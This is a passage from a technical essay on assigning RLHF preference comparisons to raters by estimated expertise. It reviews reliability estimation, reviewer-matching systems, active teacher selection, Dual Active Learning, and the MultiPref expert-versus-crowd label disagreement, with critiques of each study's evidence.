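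The same idea can give each rater a separate β for each subject. One way is to start with every β at 1, fit a reward model, and then find the β that best explains each rater's choices on each subject, given the gaps the reward model predicts. The developer then refits the reward model with the new values and repeats the process.

The theory in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes the reliability numbers (β) are known, but the paper's experiment on PRISM estimates them for groups of raters, not individuals. It estimates them together with the reward, choosing the values that make the recorded labels most probable. The labels depend only on β multiplied by the reward gap, so doubling every β and halving every reward would change nothing. To fix the scale, the method sets β to 1 for every group on the first topic. Setting it for one group would have been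 enough, and doing so for all of them also assumes that every group is equally reliable on that topic, which there's no obvious reason to believe.

### The lone expert

Methods based on agreement can go badly wrong when most raters share a misconception. Suppose the pharmacist and four generalists judge twenty comparisons about medicines. Everyone picks the right answer on ten, but on the other ten all four generalists pick a kind but wrong answer, while the pharmacist picks the right one.

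The pharmacist is always right, and the generalists are right half the time. But measured against the majority vote, the generalists score 100% and the pharmacist scores 50%, the same as chance. Step 3 therefore gives the pharmacist's labels no weight, so the second guess is the same as the first and the loop stops.

Starting the loop from the correct labels would reverse the result, with the pharmacist scoring 100% and the generalists 50%, and the loop would stay there. But a developer who had those labels wouldn't need the method. The underlying model also favours the wrong solution, because it assumes that raters err independently. Four people who each err half the time would almost never make the same ten mistakes by chance. Under the model, the raters' labels are 2^60 times (about a billion billion times) more probable if the pharmacist is guessing than if the generalists are wrong.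 Collecting more labels of this kind from the same people would make the model favour the wrong solution even more strongly.

Ana did better because the two people who outvoted her had worse records. Estimating β separately for each subject makes things harder for the pharmacist, because any good record she has on poems and recipes no longer counts when the subject is medicine.

Adding a few known answers may not help either. If the developer knew the correct answers to two of the ten difficult comparisons, the generalists would still score 90% and the pharmacist 60%, and the generalists would outvote the pharmacist on the other eight. It seems safer to estimate reliability from the known answers alone, or to start from something like a credential that doesn't depend on the other raters.

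### Profiles from past writing

Past writing also has this advantage, and researchers have studied it most in peer review. The simplest widely used tool is the Toronto Paper Matching System (TPMS), which scores a reviewer by the words her papers share with the submission, giving rare words more weight.

Mimno and McCallum (2007), in *Expertise Modeling for Matching Papers with Reviewers*, used a topic model, which learns groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "speech", "recognition" and "acoustic". Because people are experts in particular combinations of topics, their version also sorts each author's papers into clusters called personas, each with its own mixture of topics. An author gets one persona for every twenty papers, rounded up. For the computer scientist David Karger, the model grouped 64 papers mostly on graph algorithms, 35 mostly on peer-to-peer networks and 15 on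 information retrieval. It ranks reviewers for a new paper by how probable the paper's words are given each reviewer's profile.

Nine researchers then judged 650 of the proposed pairings. Of the top five reviewers the persona model suggested for each paper, 41% were relevant. A simpler method that pooled all of an author's words scored 45% for the top five but 27% for the top ten, where the persona model scored 30%. Using 75 topics instead of 200 made a bigger difference, lowering the persona model's top-five score to 31%. This is some reason to doubt that categories as broad as "STEM" are good enough for matching.

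Judges may not know much about other people's expertise, so Stelmakh and colleagues tested several algorithms against the self-ratings described above. Using the titles and abstracts of a researcher's recent papers, the algorithms predicted which of two other papers the researcher was better qualified to review. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. When the researcher was well qualified for one paper (a rating of 4 or more) and poorly qualified for the other (2 or less), the algorithms were wrong 12% to 30% of the time. When the researcher was well qualified for both but more so for one, they were wrong 36% to 43% of the time.

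These error rates may be slightly too high, because the survey asked for papers that might confuse an algorithm. They also come from only 58 people, 40% of them at one university. TPMS improved when it used full papers instead of abstracts, and its accuracy stopped rising once a profile held about eight papers.

### Language-model profiles and rubrics

Newer methods use language models to build the profile. In *RATE*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to fix what they call profile drift, in which one unusual paper distorts a reviewer's score. For example, if a document retrieval researcher has co-authored a single paper on graphs, a system that looks for the closest match among her papers will treat her as a graph expert. RATE uses a language model to extract keywords from each of her papers from the last two years and joins them into one list, keeping duplicates so that subjects she writes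 about more often appear more often. A second model then learns, without human labels, to place submissions near suitable profiles.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *MERIT* that overlap alone doesn't show whether a reviewer knows the part of the paper that matters. In their system, a language model first writes a rubric for each paper, which lists three to six kinds of expertise, marks one or two as core and gives each a weight. A small language model then searches the reviewer's publications for evidence of each kind. It should call the reviewer suitable only if she covers a core item and at least one other. During training, another language model rewards it for addressing the rubric with evidence, and gives no reward if its verdict contradicts that evidence. Running the small model on every possible pair of paper and reviewer would take too much computation, so Yang and colleagues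 use its verdicts to train a faster ranking model.

Both methods have scores on Stelmakh's dataset and on LR-Bench, a set of 1,055 self-ratings that Liu and colleagues collected by email. The table gives Yang and colleagues' figures for the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Method | Two papers, one reviewer (Stelmakh) | Two papers, one reviewer (LR-Bench) | Two reviewers, one paper (LR-Bench) |
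|---|---|---|---|
| TPMS (shared words) | 71.9% | 72.0% | 66.2% |
| SPECTER2 (trained on citations) | 75.6% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-Max, a general language model | 77.5% | 55.0% | 47.7% |
| RATE | 80.1% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
| MERIT | 81.6% | 76.8% | 75.0% |

The last column is closest to what a developer needs, because matching means choosing between raters for a given comparison. RATE and MERIT both get a quarter of those pairs wrong. The test has only about 150 pairs, so small differences in that column mean little. The gain over counting shared words is real, but modest for methods that are so much more complex.

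Asking a general language model to score each pairing gives erratic results. Qwen3-Max scored 47.7%, but it is probably not worse than random guessing. A model that gives many reviewers the same score produces ties, which count as failures here, and on a measure that doesn't penalise ties it did about as well as TPMS. In *A Dataset for Expert Reviewer Recommendation*, Karan, McQuistin and colleagues (2025) instead asked Llama models to choose between two candidates. The models' best result on Stelmakh's data beat all the earlier methods, but on two other datasets, where the task was to choose between reviewers, they did no better than word matching.

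MERIT's first stage also classifies each reviewer as suitable or unsuitable, and this matches the reviewer's own rating 71.6% of the time. A system that rejected everyone would have scored about 58%, because only about 42% of the test pairs were suitable. Yang and colleagues also found that this stage sometimes accepted reviewers because of similar-sounding terminology, and sometimes rejected reviewers whose knowledge of a neighbouring technique would have carried over.

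All these accuracies are measures of agreement with what researchers reported about themselves. They don't show that the chosen reviewers judged papers better.

None of these studies tried its method on people who rate a model's outputs, and doing so would be hard because most crowdworkers and practising pharmacists have no publications. Liu and colleagues warn that RATE may be less reliable even for researchers who publish little. A developer could instead build profiles from what raters write while rating, such as their prompts or their reasons for preferring an answer. Prompts are better evidence of interest than of knowledge. Written reasons seem more promising, since a rater who mentions bleeding when she rejects the ibuprofen answer shows that she knows the relevant fact. The rubric idea might also work here, with "interactions of blood thinners" as the core item for the warfarin question.

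### How many labels does it take?

Even with perfect test questions, measuring a rater takes a lot of them. Suppose one rater is right 75% of the time and another 85%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of test items for each rater is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.10² ≈ 250

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the 80% chance, and 0.10 is the difference in accuracy. Large differences are much cheaper to find. Telling a 60% rater from a 90% one takes about 30 items each.

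Applying the finer measurement to 22 subjects would take 5,500 test items per rater. The median participant in the Community Alignment dataset judged 67 comparisons in total. Giving raters about eighty times as much testing as work is impractical, so developers have to use ordinary labels, which also run out quickly.

The experiment in *Dual Active Learning* turned the PRISM dataset into 42,306 comparisons and sorted the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. This left an average of only about 137 comparisons for each of the 308 combinations of group and topic. If those comparisons were independent and had known answers, a developer could reliably detect a difference in accuracy of about 14 percentage points between two groups on a topic, but not one much smaller.

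The comparisons aren't independent, because participants scored up to four answers to the same opening message, and four scores make six comparisons. According to *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), PRISM has 8,011 conversations from 1,396 people, so each combination of group and topic has only about 26 conversations. PRISM also has no known answers, and its conversations lean towards values and controversial subjects, so a group with a low β may simply disagree with the others.

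There are far too few comparisons to estimate individual raters' knowledge or interests by topic. They average 1.4 per person per topic across 1,396 people and 22 topics. Even that average overstates the coverage, because the typical person had fewer than six conversations and so covered at most six topics, leaving at least sixteen with no data. Some of the existing labels are also unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues found conflicting pairs of scores in PRISM, and in 44 of these pairs the prompt, answer and model were all the same.

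Moreno, Teh and colleagues (2014) grouped crowdworkers in *Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing*, arguing that there wasn't enough information to estimate each person's bias separately. Their method infers the groups and the true labels together.

The drawback is that a group average hides differences between individuals. For example, if a group has ten pharmacists with a β of 3 and ninety generalists with a β of 0.5, its members pick the better answer 66% of the time on average at a gap of 1, equivalent to a single β of about 0.64. A system that compares averages will send the warfarin question to any other group with a β of 1, whose members get it right 73% of the time, even though the ten pharmacists would have got it right 95% of the time.

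A compromise is to start each rater's estimate at the group's average and adjust it as she submits labels. If a rater claims to know two subjects and has a credential in one, it also makes sense to test her on only those two and leave her estimates for the other twenty at the average. Thirty questions on each would be enough to tell a pharmacist from someone who is guessing, but not to rank one pharmacist above another. This plan still misses a former nurse who never mentions her old job, unless the developer occasionally asks raters questions outside the subjects they claim.

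## How should each comparison be assigned to a rater?

Once a developer has estimated how well each rater would judge each comparison, it needs a rule for assigning them. The simplest rule is to give each comparison to the best rater who is still free, but this can waste the best raters' limited time.

Suppose a pharmacist, a nurse and a generalist each have time for one comparison. The table shows how likely each is to pick the better answer.

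| | Warfarin and ibuprofen | Antibiotic dose for a child | Birthday poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| Nurse | 90% | 65% | 60% |
| Generalist | 60% | 55% | 70% |

Under the simple rule, the pharmacist gets the warfarin question, the nurse gets the antibiotic question as the best rater left for it, and the generalist gets the poem. On average, this yields 0.95 + 0.65 + 0.70 = 2.30 correct labels. A developer could instead choose the assignments with the highest total. The nurse would then get the warfarin question and the pharmacist the antibiotic question, while the generalist would keep the poem, which yields 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.70 = 2.50.

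The pharmacist is better than the nurse at both medical questions, by 5 points on warfarin and 25 on the antibiotic. The pharmacist's assignment should depend on her advantage over whoever would otherwise do the work, not just her skill.

Three raters can split three comparisons, one each, in only six ways, and standard algorithms can find the assignment with the best total for much larger groups. If a rater has time for several comparisons, the developer can enter her several times. The developer can also give more weight to comparisons where a mistake would do more harm. Assignment is harder when comparisons arrive one at a time, because the system must decide whether to use the pharmacist now or save her for a later question that may never arrive. One reasonable approach is to send her a comparison only if her advantage exceeds a threshold, and to raise the threshold as her time runs short.

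The scores in the table could also measure interest, based on raters' bids for example. But the four methods below all work with the reliability parameter β, and none of them accounts for interest. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from simulations.

### Always asking the most expert rater

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the simple rule, without workload limits, on two simulated control tasks very different from a chatbot's. A program had to learn to balance a pole on a cart (cartpole) and to make a two-legged figure walk (walker). It learned from four synthetic raters, which were formulas for choosing between two short clips of behaviour. Each rater's β was highest at the centre of its own area of expertise and fell with distance from it.

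The table shows the average and standard deviation of the reward at the end of training over five runs. "Disagreement" means the system preferred pairs of clips on which several versions of the reward model disagreed. "Similarity" means it preferred pairs of clips that resembled each other, and "hybrid" combines the two.

| Choice of rater | Choice of clips | Cartpole | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
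| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert | Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

When clips were chosen by disagreement, asking the most expert rater instead of a random one nearly doubled the reward on cartpole and more than tripled it on walker. The walker result is convincing, but the cartpole gain of 360 points could be luck, because the runs varied so much that its standard error is about 210.

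The experiment also made matching look easier than it is. The system knew every rater's true β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge wouldn't be possible with people. The four raters also had separate areas of expertise, so a randomly chosen one was probably a poor judge of most clips, and a developer whose raters have similar skills would gain less from matching.

Asking the most expert rater doesn't help when nobody is expert enough. In this simulation, all four raters had a low β when the two clips came from different areas. The same can happen with text, for example if one answer to the question about the sore knee recommends a different painkiller and the other recommends exercises. The pharmacist can judge the first answer properly and a physiotherapist can judge the second, but neither can compare the two well.

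Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried using similarity to avoid such pairs. It gave the highest average on walker but did worse than disagreement on cartpole, possibly because comparing two nearly identical clips gives the reward model little information. The hybrid beat disagreement on average in both tasks, though by less than the spread between runs. With text, a developer could instead ask the pharmacist and the physiotherapist to discuss the pair. Either way, the system needs a minimum β and should set aside any comparison for which no rater reaches it.

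### Asking the rater whose answer would teach most

A less reliable label is sometimes more useful than a more reliable one. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that chooses which rater to ask. It assigns a probability to every possible reward function and updates the probabilities with each label.

1. Pick two items at random.
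2. For each rater, use β and the current probabilities to work out how likely each of the two possible choices is.
3. Calculate how far the updated estimate would be from the true reward, on average over both choices.
4. Ask the rater with the smallest expected error, then update the probabilities.

In one case, answers A and B are known to differ in reward by 1, but either could be better. In another, A is known to be better, but the gap could be 1 or 3. If both possibilities are equally likely, the best estimate of the gap has an expected squared error of 1 in each case before any labels. The table shows the error after one label from the pharmacist (β = 3) or the generalist (β = 0.5).

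| What the system doesn't know | After asking the pharmacist | After asking the generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Whether A is better by 1 or by 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The pharmacist's label leaves little doubt about which answer is better. It is weak evidence about the size of the gap, because she would nearly always pick A whether the gap was 1 or 3. The generalist would pick A 62% of the time at a gap of 1 and 82% at a gap of 3, so his choice is slightly better evidence about the size. But his advantage here is tiny compared with the pharmacist's in the other case.

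Barnett and colleagues tested the method on an invented restaurant recommendation problem, using 21 simulated raters with β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The reward depended on how clean a restaurant was, how spicy its food was and whether it catered for vegans. Over 100 questions, repeated for 100 different reward functions, the method ended with a lower average error than always asking the most reliable rater, asking a random one, or always asking one with a β of 1. It mostly chose reliable raters at first, to establish which restaurants were better, and then less reliable ones, to establish by how much.

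Part of this gain may not matter in practice, because the error measures include errors in the overall scale of the reward. Doubling every reward wouldn't change which restaurant is best. It also wouldn't change any choice made by perfectly reliable raters, so their choices could never reveal the scale.

The method is also limited because it assumes that each rater's β is known and is the same for all questions. It looks only one question ahead and doesn't account for what raters charge.

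### Weighing an answer against its cost

Freedman and colleagues add costs and planning. They call their version of the problem a hidden utility bandit, after the "bandit" problems in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts.

At each step the system either pulls one of several arms or asks a rater to compare two items. Pulling an arm produces an item, such as an apple or a banana, and earns the item's value, but the system doesn't observe that value. It can learn which items are worth more only by asking raters, which may cost a fee and uses up a step that could have earned something. The system is given each rater's β and fee. The objective is to maximize earnings after fees, with later earnings counting for less.

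Their method, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), keeps a large set of weighted guesses about the hidden values and what each arm produces. Before each step, it simulates many possible sequences of arm pulls, questions and answers, and estimates the total reward that would follow each first move. To keep this manageable, it simulates only a limited number of moves in detail and assumes that the system will then keep pulling whichever arm looks best. It makes the most promising first move, updates its guesses and plans again. Unlike the method of Barnett and colleagues, ATS can give up some reward now to ask a question because the answer will improve many later decisions. With enough simulation, its choices approach the best possible ones, but there is no guarantee of how close they get with a realistic amount of computing.

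The main test was a simulated system that recommends conferences to a PhD student. Three conferences publish different mixes of theoretical, applied and benchmark papers, and three professors can say which type of paper is more relevant. Freedman and colleagues ran each method 25 times on each of 20 versions of the problem, with 1,000 steps per run. ATS earned more on average than methods that asked questions only during the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, and it estimated the hidden values more accurately. A version of ATS that could choose when to ask but not whom did much worse, and usually failed to identify the best conference.

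The professors' β values probably explain much of this. They were 0, 0.01 and 50, so one professor answered at random and another was almost infallible. The middle one was nearly as useless as the first, because even at a gap of 8 she would pick the more relevant type of paper only 52% of the time. A system that chose professors at random got an almost worthless answer two times out of three, and the methods that stopped asking early relied on the middle professor alone. The experiment shows that avoiding terrible raters helps, but it's much weaker evidence that choosing carefully between decent ones does.

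Freedman and colleagues suggest that asking the middle professor can sometimes be more informative than asking the best one, since her mistakes reveal how big the gaps are. That's right in principle, but with a β of 0.01, estimating a gap with a standard error of 1 would take about 40,000 of her answers.

In a second simulation, the "raters" were three kinds of COVID-19 test, and the arms were two vaccines and no vaccine. ATS identified the better vaccine, but a method that pulled arms at random and never tested anyone scored slightly higher, probably because it avoided the cost of testing. The score did not include the benefit of knowing which vaccine worked once the trial was over. Similarly, expensive labels are worth buying only if a developer will use the reward model enough afterwards.

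ATS requires an estimate of each rater's β, which Freedman and colleagues show how to get from repeated judgements of the same comparison. If a rater picks the worse answer with probability P, then ln(1/P − 1) equals β times the gap. At a gap of 1, for example, a rater who errs 5% of the time has a β of about 2.9. If the gap is unknown, the estimates are still comparable as long as all raters judged the same pair.

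In a simulation with true β values of 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell a good rater from a bad one, but not to estimate a β of 0.01. Real raters would also remember their earlier answers, so repeating the same question many times wouldn't work.

The paper also includes two formulas for the number of questions needed to learn the hidden values, but neither can be right as printed. Let p be the lowest accuracy of any rater on any question, κ the required confidence and r the number of correct answers needed. The paper gives the maximum number of questions as r(1 − p)/(pκ). For 100 correct answers, an accuracy of 75% and a confidence of 95%, this is 35 questions, which can't produce 100 correct answers. The mistake seems to be that the formula starts from the expected number of wrong answers only.

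The minimum for N items is supposed to be log(κ/p)·N(N − 1)/(2 log(1 − p)), which is negative whenever κ is greater than p. Both numbers also fall as the required confidence rises, but they should increase. The simulations don't depend on either formula.

### Choosing the comparison as well as the rater

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun describe a method that chooses the comparison and the rater together. It uses a separate β for each subject, which they present as new, although Daniels-Koch and Freedman had already let β vary with the comparison.

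The method treats an answer's reward as a weighted sum of numerical features that a language model extracts from the text. The system has to learn the weights, θ. If z is the difference between the two answers' features, the gap in reward is θᵀz. A rater whose β on the subject is known picks the better answer with probability p, given by the usual formula for fallible choice. Each label then adds

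β² · p(1 − p) · zzᵀ

to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the labels pin down the weights. As the matrix's determinant grows, the range of weights that fit the labels shrinks. The algorithm therefore tries to make the determinant as large as possible.

1. Estimate the weights from a small starting set of labels.
2. For every available comparison and every rater, use the current weights to calculate how much a label would increase the determinant.
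3. Collect the label that would increase it most, and estimate the weights again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

A shortcut makes step 2 much faster. If H is the information collected so far, a new label multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + β² · p(1 − p) · zᵀH⁻¹z. The factor zᵀH⁻¹z is large when earlier labels provide little information about the kind of difference between these two answers. It is the same for every rater, so the best rater for each comparison is the one with the highest β² · p(1 − p).

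Liu, Shi and Sun prove that the most informative rater isn't always the one with the highest β. Raising β increases β², but it also pushes p towards 1, which brings p(1 − p) closer to zero. In the simplest example, there is one feature with a true weight of 1, so z equals the gap and the information in a label is β² · gap² · p(1 − p).

| Gap | Rater | Picks the better answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
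| 1 | β = 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 1 | β = 5 | 99% | 0.166 |
| 0.1 | β = 1 | 52% | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | β = 5 | 62% | 0.059 |

At a gap of 1, the less reliable rater provides about 18% more information, despite making far more mistakes. At a gap of 0.1, the more reliable rater provides over 20 times as much. In this example, the information depends only on the product of β and the gap. It peaks when that product is about 2.4, where the rater picks the better answer 92% of the time. Above that, the label becomes more predictable and so provides less information. At a gap of 3, the pharmacist's label (β = 3) provides 0.01 units of information and the generalist's (β = 0.5) provides 0.34.

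This doesn't make the generalist more likely to be right. The calculation is for estimating the sizes of rewards from many labels. If the aim is to get one label right, a higher β is always better.

Suppose the system has to determine from 100 labels whether a gap is 1 or 2. Raters with a β of 1 would pick the worse answer about 27 times if the gap is 1 and 12 times if it's 2, so the system can easily distinguish the two. Raters with a β of 5 would pick the worse answer less than once on average in either case, so their labels would show almost immediately which answer is better, but not by how much.

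The right rater depends on what the label is for. If a developer is building a test set, or checking whether an answer about ibuprofen is dangerous, it should ask a pharmacist. If the developer is fitting a reward model to thousands of labels, it also needs to learn how much each feature of an answer matters, and some labels from less reliable raters could help with that.

A generalist's errors help measure the gap in quality between two answers only if he makes fewer of them as the gap grows, as the model assumes. If he picks the dangerous answer 60% of the time because he has never heard of the bleeding risk, a model with his β set to 0.5 will estimate that the dangerous answer is better by 0.8.

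Liu, Shi and Sun also recommend, based on the theorem, that developers not rely only on lawyers for legal questions, because people from other fields can provide valuable insights. The theorem doesn't support this, because a non-lawyer in their model differs from a lawyer only in error rate. It better supports the more modest conclusion that a developer shouldn't spend an expert's time on comparisons where the better answer is already obvious.

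The paper's other main guarantee is that, with enough labels, the method estimates the weights as precisely as the best possible plan, when precision is measured by the determinant. The method does at least as well as choosing only comparisons or only raters. The guarantee holds only if the β values are known, the weighted sum describes the reward correctly, and all raters share the same reward. The method ignores fees and workload limits, so it could send most comparisons to the same few people.

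Having a β for each subject also requires every comparison to have a subject, and some may not. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 30% of participants' opening prompts didn't fit any of the 22 topics.

An earlier version of the *Dual Active Learning* paper includes a simulation with 20 raters, five types of question and 10,000 possible comparisons. The raters' β values were random numbers between 0 and 2. After 1,000 labels, the average error in the estimated weights was 2.81 when the system picked both raters and comparisons at random, 1.96 when it selected only the raters, 1.40 when it selected only the comparisons and 1.15 when it selected both. Selecting the comparisons therefore reduced the error more than selecting the raters did.

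In the same version, Liu, Shi and Sun found that a wider range of β values among raters generally led to better decisions. They attributed this to having more varied raters to choose from. But they widened the range by raising its upper limit from 1 to 2 and then to 3, which also made the raters better on average, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of better raters.

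### What happened with real conversations

Liu, Shi and Sun then tested the method on PRISM, using their group estimates of β. They trained reward models on the labels each method selected, then used each model to pick one of the two to four answers to each question. The table shows the average score that participants had given the picked answers, on PRISM's 100-point scale. The batch size is the number of labels the system chooses before it updates its estimates.

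| What the system chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all at random) | 68.71 | 69.27 |
| Comparisons only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Raters only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Comparisons and raters | 69.74 | 69.78 |

Choosing only the raters scored 0.62 points higher than random choice with batches of 50, but 0.16 points lower with batches of 100. Random choice doesn't use the estimates, so batch size shouldn't affect it, yet its score differed by 0.57 points between the two batch sizes. That difference is nearly as large as the gain from choosing raters, so the gain could easily be chance. The paper's significance tests don't settle this, because they compare each alternative only with the full method.

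The case for choosing raters is stronger when the system also chooses the comparisons. Adding the choice of rater then raised the score by about 1.3 points at both batch sizes. Choosing only the comparisons did worse than choosing neither, perhaps because the most informative comparisons are also difficult, and a randomly chosen rater often gets them wrong.

The same pattern appeared when Liu, Shi and Sun tested the reward models on nine sets of comparisons from RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Three sets covered general instructions and six covered programming. Testing two batch sizes on each set gave 18 results. Choosing only the raters beat random choice in 8 of them, while choosing both the raters and the comparisons beat it in 17.

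But the PRISM experiment has a serious problem as evidence about real raters. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts and scored the answers themselves, so only one person judged each comparison. If the algorithm assigns a comparison to a different group, there is no human label from that group to collect. The paper states only that labels follow the choice formula, and the supplement's description of the data doesn't explain where the missing labels came from.

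The researchers may have generated labels from the formula, using the estimated β values and rewards. In that case the training labels were partly simulated, and the simulated raters behaved exactly as the method assumes. Or they may have let the algorithm choose only among recorded labels. The first explanation seems more likely, because the version that chooses only raters picks a comparison at random first, and with one recorded rater per comparison it would have had only one rater to choose from. The scores used to evaluate the reward models did come from people, so the results still have some value, but they don't show what would have happened if the chosen people had judged those comparisons.

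Another experiment avoided the missing labels by using three language models as raters, since they can judge any comparison. On two other sets of prompts and answers, the full method again produced more accurate reward models than the alternatives. But Liu, Shi and Sun required each rater's β values to average 2 across five types of question, so no rater could be more reliable than another overall. This assumption would be unrealistic for human raters. Selecting 5,000 labels in batches of 50 also took about six hours of computing, or nearly four minutes per batch, which would be inconvenient if raters were waiting for work.

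Existing data could support a better test. In MultiPref, four people, some of them subject experts, judged each comparison. A researcher could hide all the labels, use each assignment rule to choose one of the four raters, and reveal only that rater's label. If the records show who gave each label, every label in the test would come from a person who judged that comparison.

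## Do subject experts give better preference labels?

The MultiPref dataset can help show whether experts give better preference labels, because experts and crowdworkers judged the same comparisons. Miranda and colleagues built it in 2024 to study when a comparison should go to a person and when to an AI judge. It has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each one on a five-point scale, from a clear preference for one answer, through a tie, to a clear preference for the other.

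Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) report in *ResponseRank* that the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant domain. Experts were therefore somewhat matched by subject, but only through credentials, and some prompts hardly have a relevant domain. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and another wanted a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky".

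### How often the pools disagree

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by one independent researcher, compared the two pools' labels. Each pool had only two raters, so there was no majority when they disagreed. The paper therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons (28% of the total) where both experts gave the same verdict (A, B or a tie) and both crowdworkers did too. The pools' verdicts differed on 23.6% of these. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons, and in the remaining disagreements one pool called a tie.

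Jha treats the 9.2% as a minimum because pairs of raters are more likely to agree on easy comparisons. But the same 265 comparisons are only 2.5% of the whole dataset. Counting the rest requires a rule for when a pool's two raters disagree. Depending on the rule, the pools pick opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of all comparisons.

The two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. That is a lot for subject experts, but raters who chose at random among the three possible verdicts, in roughly the proportions found in the data, would disagree more often, about 64% of the time.

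Jha doesn't report how often the crowdworkers split, but the other numbers allow a rough estimate. The crowdworkers agreed with each other on 2,885 of the about 5,220 comparisons where the experts agreed, and split on the other 45%. They probably split more often on the comparisons that divided the experts, which would put their overall rate near the experts' 50% or somewhat above it. A graduate degree therefore doesn't seem to have made raters in MultiPref much more consistent.

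### Is the difference real?

Some of the disagreement between the pools must be chance. Suppose all four raters, experts and crowdworkers alike, independently pick the better answer 82% of the time. When both pairs agree internally, they will still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. Jha's 9.2% could therefore arise without any difference in expertise.

The comparisons where two of the four raters chose A and two chose B can show whether the two pools differ by more than chance. If expertise makes no difference, the two experts should agree in a third of these comparisons, because only one of the other three raters agrees with any given expert. The 265 reversals should then come with about 530 comparisons where each pool split one against one. If there are far fewer than 530, the pools do differ. Jha doesn't report this number, but anyone with the dataset could count it.

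Another of Jha's results does suggest a small real difference. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in roughly 3,500 comparisons, so if expert and crowd raters were interchangeable, chance should produce a standard deviation of only about 1 point.

These shifts weren't large enough to change the ranking of the six models. Jha estimates a 28% chance that at least one model would have changed places, rising to 86% with ten models and over 99% with twenty. The estimates for larger rankings assume that the models are evenly spaced and shift independently. But even a very stable ranking would be weak evidence about training. A ranking averages over thousands of comparisons, so reversals in opposite directions cancel out, whereas a reward model learns from each label.

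The pools also disagreed about as often when one model was much better than the other (51%) as when the two were closely matched (48%). The usual formula for fallible choice predicts less disagreement as the gap in quality between two answers grows, but Jha measured the gap between the models' overall quality. A much better model can still give the worse answer to a particular prompt, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the formula.

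MT-Bench is a set of test conversations for chatbots. Its authors and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same pairs of answers. They picked opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 pairs where neither group was internally divided. That rate is almost the same as in MultiPref, although neither group consisted of ordinary crowdworkers. The sample is small and the tasks are different, but a reversal rate of 9% doesn't seem to be peculiar to comparisons between experts and crowdworkers.

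### Which pool is right?

Even if the pools differ, we can't tell from the labels alone which pool is right. If two pharmacists choose the curt warning about ibuprofen and two crowdworkers choose the kind answer, the pharmacists have probably noticed the bleeding risk. If the same thing happens with the necklace question, people with graduate degrees may just prefer a different style of writing. Since Zhang and colleagues traced few of MultiPref's disagreements to errors, taste could explain many of the reversals.

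AI judges can't settle the question either. Jha had three language models judge samples of 2,500 comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts. The gap was 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points on comparisons where a model gave the same verdict with the answers in either order. On all comparisons it was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the models it could have been chance. The models were also poor judges, since swapping the order of the answers reversed their choice in 24% to 45% of cases.

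Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, so that the models learned the crowd's taste, but hasn't tested this. Another possible explanation is that the experts' labels are a bit noisier, in which case even a perfect judge would agree with them less often.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) chose subjects where expertise should matter more. They wrote 25 prompts about dietetics and 25 about mental health, and asked ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of AI answers. An AI judge agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 68% of the time, with the psychologists' 64%, and with lay users' 80%.

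If everyone judged the same pairs, laypeople and experts must have disagreed on at least 12% of the dietetics comparisons and 16% of the mental health ones, and the true figures could be much higher. This study is better evidence than MultiPref that experts choose differently, because its experts were practitioners and all the prompts were about their field. Szymanski and colleagues treat the experts' judgement as the standard. That makes sense for judging whether an answer follows disease-management guidelines, but they also asked which answer was clearer or more encouraging, and a client may be as good a judge of that as a psychologist.

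### Answers about health

The warfarin example assumes that laypeople can like an answer that a professional would reject, and this does happen. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that laypeople found AI-generated medical advice persuasive and satisfying even when physicians considered it inaccurate, and warns that people might act on it. The study is about trust rather than preference labels, but a rater who would follow bad advice would presumably also choose it when labeling.

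Lay opinion is sometimes related to accuracy, however. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions. The laypeople liked all three models about equally. They tended to trust Gemini's answers more when the physicians rated them more accurate, but they tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate and complete. The lay group was tiny and had an average age of about 25, so these correlations could easily change with other people.

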